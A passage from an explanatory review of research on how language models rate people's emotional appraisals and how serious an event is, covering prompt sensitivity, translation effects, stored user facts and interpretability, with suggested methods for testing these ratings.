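| Certainty | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Congruence | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Control | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Accountability | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty. The table supports this for control, but observers also found control hardest. Claude's errors on accountability were no larger than its errors on relevance. GPT-5.2 did worse than observers at judging whether someone else was responsible (0.45 against 0.40) and whether the event was intentional (0.43 against 0.41).

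If models are weak at judging control, that would matter for their gravity ratings, because savings help after a job loss partly by letting a person keep some control. But it is easier to judge how much control Maria's savings give her than how much control a stranger felt they had.

The commercial models came closer to the experiencers than the observers did on all five appraisals except accountability, where GPT-5.2 was about level with the observers. This comparison favors the models because it uses individual observers' errors, and the average of five observers would probably be more accurate. The accounts also contain strong hints, because the chatbot asked people how the situation had left them feeling.

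### Swapping one person's appraisals for another's

Sun and colleagues tested whether the models respond to a change. They added the experiencer's written appraisals to the account and asked the models for ratings, then replaced these appraisals with an observer's and asked again. For each statement, they used only cases where the experiencer and the observer had rated it on opposite sides of the midpoint.

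A writer and an observer can appraise the same event very differently. In one account, a friend's mother had died at 96 after a long period of ill health, and the writer felt "OK". When asked how the situation had helped or hurt them, the writer answered that it hadn't really done either. An observer who imagined being in the writer's place answered, "It hurt me as someone who I knew died." A model that takes the written appraisals into account should rate the situation as worse when it reads the observer's answer than when it reads the writer's.

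Sun and colleagues correlated the change in the model's rating with the difference between the observer's rating and the experiencer's. They report moderate to strong positive correlations for Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen on most of the 22 statements, weaker ones for Llama and PsyLLM, and almost none for EmoLLaMa. For the strength of emotions, all models except EmoLLaMa responded strongly, especially to statements about whether the situation was good or bad for the person. They responded less strongly to statements about which positive emotions the person felt.

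As with the dilemmas, how well a model did on single descriptions did not reliably predict how it responded to a change. Without added appraisals, Llama and PsyLLM identified the experiencers' negative emotions slightly better than observers did, scoring 0.60 and 0.59 against the observers' 0.56 (where 1 is perfect). But when the appraisals changed, their predictions of these emotions followed the human differences much less closely than the predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen did.

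The correlations show whether a model's ratings move in the right direction, and to some extent whether they move more where people differ more. Like any correlation, they can't show whether the changes are the right size, and the way Sun and colleagues selected the cases makes this problem worse. Ratings on opposite sides of the midpoint differ by at least 2 points on a five-point scale, so the human differences are all large and either positive or negative. Here is an invented example with four cases:

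| Case | Human difference | Model's change |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | −1 |
| B | −2 | −1 |
| C | 2 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 1 |

The correlation is 0.98, although the model's changes are on average only 40% as large as the human differences. A model that always moved its rating by one point in the right direction would get an almost perfect correlation. Reporting the slope of the model's changes against the human differences would show that the model under-reacts.

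Another limitation is that the human differences are between two people who read or lived through the same event and disagreed about it. No one rated the same account twice, once with each set of appraisals, so these differences are not really shifts in a person's rating. Part of the disagreement may come from how the two people use the scale, and the written appraisals given to the model wouldn't show this.

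The swapped texts also often contain the answer. If one person writes that they had no control and another writes that they had some, a model can get the direction right from those words alone. A test of circumstances requires a harder inference, such as concluding from Maria's "two weeks" of savings that she has little control.

Sun and colleagues also ran the four smaller models repeatedly on each account to test whether their answers varied most where the observers disagreed most. The correlation was 0.20 for Qwen, below 0.1 for Llama and PsyLLM, and slightly negative for EmoLLaMa, so variation in these models' answers is a poor sign that people would disagree about a case.

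### When models write their own appraisals

A model might rate events better if it first wrote down how the person would appraise them. Sun and colleagues tested this by having each model write appraisals of an account, then giving it both the account and its appraisals. The table shows the approximate results for negative emotions.

| What the model read | Error in strength: Claude | Error in strength: GPT-5.2 | Score for naming emotions: Claude | Score for naming emotions: GPT-5.2 |
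|---|---|---|---|---|
| The account alone | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| The account and the experiencer's appraisals | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| The account and the model's own appraisals | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The experiencer's appraisals helped slightly with the strength of emotions, while the models' own made both results worse. GPT-5.2's score for naming emotions fell below the observers' 0.56. The damage is surprising because two human evaluators had judged 57% of Claude's and GPT-5.2's written appraisals to be consistent with the experiencer's, compared with 45% of the observers'. (The evaluators often disagreed with each other, so these percentages are rough.)

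Sun and colleagues suggest that exaggerated language may be part of the reason. In one account, a basketball fan upset by his team's loss wrote that he hadn't felt in control because he was only watching from home. Claude's version also said he had no control, but added that he felt "completely powerless and frustrated". A model that reads this version could easily overestimate how bad the fan felt.

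The effect on a shift is harder to predict. The gap between a model's ratings grows if it exaggerates the graver description more than the milder one, but shrinks if it pushes both towards the top of the scale. Sun and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so their result may not apply to models that reason before answering. Sauter and Schirmer compared GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and off. Five of the six average shifts were smaller with reasoning on, but only Qwen3-8B's shift for consequences changed by more than 0.015, falling from 0.175 to 0.116.

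## How the prompt and irrelevant details alter a rating

A shift in a model's ratings depends on both the model and how it is asked. Claude and GPT-5.2 judged emotions less accurately after writing their own appraisals, and in the 2023 stress questionnaire study, GPT-4's ratings of control depended on the question format.

If a model's rating also changes when only irrelevant details change, we have less reason to think that the model is sensitive to circumstances. For example, a 12-point rise when Maria's savings run out is weak evidence if the rating also rises 9 points when the description says she works for a stationery firm instead of a packaging firm.

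### Instructions for rating symptoms

*A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation* varies the prompt in many ways, though it concerns symptoms rather than the seriousness of an event. Its 1,437 participants had responded to the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center. They answered questions aloud for an average of seven and a half minutes and rated 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress from 1 to 5, for a total between 17 and 85. Eleven models estimated these totals from transcripts of the answers.

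The researchers tested different kinds of added information on Llama 3.1 70B. These are the results when the model estimated the total directly and saw no scored examples:

| Added to the prompt | Average error in points | Correlation with people's own scores |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.02 | 0.44 |
| Definitions of four groups of symptoms | 10.03 | 0.46 |
| The 17 symptoms on the questionnaire | 10.35 | 0.45 |
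| The fact that the interviews were about life after the attack | 9.66 | 0.47 |
| The interview questions | 12.34 | 0.41 |
| The usual distribution of scores | 7.80 | 0.45 |

According to the note about the distribution, most people score between 17 and 30, and scores above 50 are fairly rare. Adding the note cut the average error by 29% but hardly changed the correlation. It mostly helped the model use a more realistic range of scores, and did little to help it tell who had worse symptoms.

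That note describes the scale. The mention of the attack describes the participants, but it was the same for all 1,437 of them, so it could only change how the model read each account. Information about one person, such as Maria's savings, belongs in the description rather than the instructions.

Mixing the two kinds of information could distort a shift. Suppose a researcher tells a model that most life events score below 40 and that it should give higher ratings only with clear evidence. If this lowers both of Maria's ratings by 15 points, the shift between them stays the same. If it lowers the higher rating more, the shift shrinks, although the model has no new information about Maria. The study can't show which is more likely, because each participant gave only one account.

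Asking for a single total was also more accurate than asking for a score for each of the four groups of symptoms and adding them up. With no added information, the average error was 11.02 points for the total and 13.91 for the sum. The researchers suggest that errors accumulate in the sum because the model's four scores were less closely related to one another than people's were. But the two prompts used different scales (17 to 85 for the total, 0 to 4 for each group), which could explain some of the difference. Adding up separate ratings of Maria's money worries, lost status and lost routine may likewise give a different shift from asking for an overall rating.

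Scored examples sometimes made ratings much less accurate. Adding three transcripts with their scores to the prompt for the four groups raised Llama's average error from 10.95 to 15.93 points and GPT-4o mini's from 13.66 to 22.75. Llama's correlation stayed at 0.43, so the examples had mainly moved its ratings to the wrong part of the scale. Reference events with assigned numbers might do the same to a model's gravity ratings, so it is worth testing the model with and without them.

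More built-in reasoning helped a little. Between the lowest and highest settings, o3-mini's average error fell from 9.56 to 8.23 points and its correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.42. GPT-5's error fell from 8.18 to 7.72, but the improvement was not significant. Telling a model to think step by step reduced the largest Llama model's error from 13.80 to 11.35 points but slightly increased GPT-4o mini's.

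### What rescaling can repair

Rescaling the models' estimates to match the mean and spread of people's scores reduced Llama's average error from 10.95 to 8.25 points. It barely changed o3-mini's error (8.81 before, 8.85 after) and increased GPT-5's from 7.89 to 8.49.

Rescaling can make good estimates worse because uncertain estimates should vary less than the true scores. GPT-5's estimates correlated with people's scores at 0.44, so to minimize squared error, the estimates' standard deviation should be only 0.44 times that of people's scores. Stretching the estimates to match the spread of people's scores makes the wrong ones more extreme.

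Rescaling can enlarge the difference between a model's ratings of paired descriptions when the model uses too little of the scale, but it can't help when a circumstance doesn't change the model's rating, because a difference of 0 stays 0.

### GPT-4's ratings of 21 appraisals

*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) used 1,200 short descriptions of emotional events. The people who lived through the events had rated them from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden the event was and how much control they had. Five observers had then guessed these ratings from each description, and GPT-4 did the same.

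GPT-4's answers were fairly repeatable. When it rated 108 of the descriptions five times each, the ratings from any two runs correlated at 0.87 on average. The correlation was 0.97 for pleasantness but only 0.68 for whether the person had anticipated the consequences. Two runs typically differed by about 0.6 points.

With the basic prompt, GPT-4's typical error against the ratings of the people who experienced the events was 1.45 points (a root mean square, which gives large errors more weight), compared with 1.57 for an individual observer. But the most common answer among the five observers had an error of 0.99, compared with 1.12 for the most common answer in five runs of GPT-4.

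For the five runs, Ruder and colleagues also asked the model how confident it was in its ratings. The typical error of a single answer was 1.61 points in these runs, compared with 1.45 without the added question. The question may have caused the increase, since averaging a single answer's error over five runs shouldn't make it larger, but they did not test the question's effect separately.

Voting also reduced the error by a suspiciously large amount, from 1.61 to 1.12. If two runs differ by only 0.6 points, removing all the variation between runs would reduce an error of 1.61 to about 1.55. Either the answers varied far more with the extra question, or the two figures are not comparable.

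In another version, GPT-4 first had to name the emotion the person had felt and rate its intensity. The error after voting rose from 1.12 to 1.22, but the effect varied widely by question. The error fell from 1.14 to 0.89 for whether the event clashed with the person's own standards, and rose from 1.03 to 2.26 for whether the person had caused the event. An error of 2.26 is worse than a rater would get by always answering 3, which could never be wrong by more than 2 points on this scale. GPT-4 had to return its ratings as a bare list in a fixed order, so it may have put some in the wrong place. A researcher who sees a rating change with the prompt should rule out this kind of mistake before looking for a psychological explanation.

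Ruder and colleagues used one wording for each appraisal, so their results can't show how much the wording matters. They did find that both GPT-4 and the observers made smaller errors on longer descriptions, up to about 400 or 500 characters. The two-sentence description of Maria's job loss has about 115 characters, and the full one, with her rent, benefit and job prospects, has about 430.

Longer descriptions presumably help because they contain more facts, so padding a short one would not have the same benefit. An extra sentence in one of two paired descriptions could change how accurately the model rates the event as well as how serious the event seems, which is another reason to keep the pair equally long.

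### The same post in English and Chinese

A translated description should get about the same rating as the original, unless people who speak the two languages would judge it differently. *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* compares how GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B sorted social media posts in English and Chinese into four levels of depression, from minimal (0) to severe (3). Each model judged each post 30 times in each language, and the researchers kept the most common answer.

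Both models gave lower ratings in Chinese. The average fell by 0.082 levels for GPT-4o (95% interval 0.050 to 0.113) and by 0.040 for Qwen3 (0.004 to 0.077). On a scale from 0 to 100, these changes would be about 2.7 and 1.3 points.

The ratings fell only slightly on average, but they fell most for moderate and severe posts. This brings the ratings of mild and severe cases closer together, so the difference in rating between two descriptions could be smaller in Chinese than in English. People whose posts are rated too low might also be overlooked. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 too low only in English, out of roughly 1,000 (a total implied by the published rates).

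The English ratings were not clearly more accurate. On average, GPT-4o rated the posts too high by 0.29 levels in English and 0.21 in Chinese, and it chose the correct level for 45% of the posts in English and 43% in Chinese. The researchers link the differences between languages to cultural attitudes towards mental illness and ways of expressing distress. That is plausible, but they compared both sets of ratings with the labels of the original English posts, so we don't know whether Chinese readers would also have given lower ratings.

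The instructions were translated along with the posts, so it is impossible to tell which of the two mattered. Without the sentence that gave the model a role, the differences between languages grew to 0.118 levels for GPT-4o and 0.075 for Qwen3. With another translation program, the differences were 0.070 and 0.045. These checks used fewer runs, but they suggest that the size of the language effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

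### Stored facts about the user

Some chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later prompts. In *DRIFTLENS*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether irrelevant facts about the user change how models reason. They selected 422 questions about dilemmas and decisions whose answers shouldn't depend on who is asking. Before each question, they added a sentence such as "I have a distinctive nose."

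The models wrote out their reasoning in steps. Another model labelled each step with one of 11 kinds of value, such as cultural respect or emotional connection. Fang and colleagues then measured how much the sequence of labels differed with and without the added sentence, a difference they call drift.

Answers drift somewhat even when the prompt is unchanged, because they are partly random. Above that baseline, irrelevant personal facts increased drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by about 30% to 50%. Accounts of major life events, such as a bereavement or a job loss, increased it by 78%. Empty additions such as "Hi." increased it by 11%, which was not significant. The other three models also drifted significantly after personal facts.

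This does not establish that personal facts change answers they should not affect. The drift measure covers only the stated reasons, and Fang and colleagues say the final answers often remained plausible. They show changed answers in just two worked examples, and only one is a reversal. In that example, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted. The model answered yes when it had no stored fact about the user, but no when the user had described themselves as conventionally attractive. One reversal could easily be due to chance, since the answers included some randomness.

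The added texts also differed in length. The empty additions were at most a word or two, the personal facts were usually one sentence, and the life events were several sentences. The longer types of text produced more drift, so some of it may come from length. Adding an irrelevant paragraph as long as the account of a bereavement would have shown how much drift length alone causes.

Part of the drift may come from how the answer is formatted. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to drift less, starting from a score of 0.242. The score fell by 0.013 to 0.018 when the training also rewarded a fixed answer format, but by only 0.003 to 0.007 when it didn't.

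Gravity ratings allow a more direct test, because they are already numbers. A researcher could put the sentence about the nose before both descriptions of Maria's job loss and check whether either rating changes. The researcher could then replace that sentence with one saying that the user recently lost a job. The user's job loss might be a good reason for a chatbot to answer more gently, but it doesn't make Maria's loss any more serious for her.

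### Changing an appraisal inside the model

A model's written explanation is a poor guide to what caused its rating. In the study of post-traumatic stress, three graduate students checked 359 claims from Llama's explanations and judged that what the person had said supported 95% of them. But when the students used each claim to judge whether the model had overestimated or underestimated severity, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. An explanation can therefore match what the person said without showing whether the rating is correct.

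Mechanistic studies look for causes in the model's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies activation patterns that correspond to appraisals and changes them while a model infers someone's emotion. Strengthening the pattern for self-agency, meaning that the person caused the event, changed the inferred emotion from sadness to guilt, as appraisal theory predicts.

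This is better evidence about causes than a correlation between a pattern and an emotion, because the researchers changed the pattern themselves. It shows that such a pattern can influence which emotion the model infers, but not that a change in the description normally works the same way. An artificial change may be stronger than any that a description produces, or may affect other things too. For instance, steering a model's moral choices made it more likely to break rules whether or not the dilemma included the added context.

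To explain a gravity rating in this way, a researcher would have to show three things:

- Changing Maria's savings from two years to two weeks changes the model's internal pattern for control.
- Changing that pattern alone raises the rating, while a random change of the same size does not.
- Keeping the pattern fixed while the savings change removes most of the shift.

The guilt experiment is evidence for something like the middle point, but for emotions rather than seriousness. If the shift remained when the pattern was fixed, the model would have to be using other information, possibly something as superficial as an association between "weeks" and urgency.

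### Separating the circumstance from the prompt

A researcher doesn't need access to a model's activations to find out whether a shift is mostly an effect of the prompt. The following procedure uses only ratings:

1. Before collecting any ratings, choose a main prompt, several alternatives and the tolerance for the invariance tests. The alternatives can vary the wording of the question, the scale, the order of the instructions and the language.
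2. Give people and the model the same definitions and the same information about the scale.
3. With each prompt, collect many separate ratings of both descriptions, of the two control versions (irrelevant detail and paraphrase), and of the first description after an irrelevant fact about the user.
4. For each prompt, compare the shift with the changes that the irrelevant edits cause, and calculate a margin of error for the difference.

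The results for Maria's job loss might look like this (all numbers are invented):

| Prompt | Savings for two years | Savings for two weeks | Shift | Change when only the firm is different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 52 | 70 | 18 | 1 |
| With a definition of seriousness | 48 | 65 | 17 | 0 |
| With a note that most events score below 40 | 30 | 42 | 12 | 1 |
| Translated into Chinese | 50 | 59 | 9 | 8 |

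The rating of the first description varies by 22 points across the three English prompts, but the savings always shift the rating much more than the firm does. The model is responding to the savings, and the researcher should report that this shift ranges from 12 to 18 points, not only the 18 from the plain question. To judge whether 12 points is too little, the researcher needs ratings from people who read the same note about the scale.

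In Chinese, changing the firm adds 8 points to the rating and removing the savings changes it by 9, so the 9 points are not good evidence that the model takes the savings into account. One badly translated word could have added the 8 points, so the researcher should try other irrelevant details and a second translation before concluding that the model fails in Chinese.
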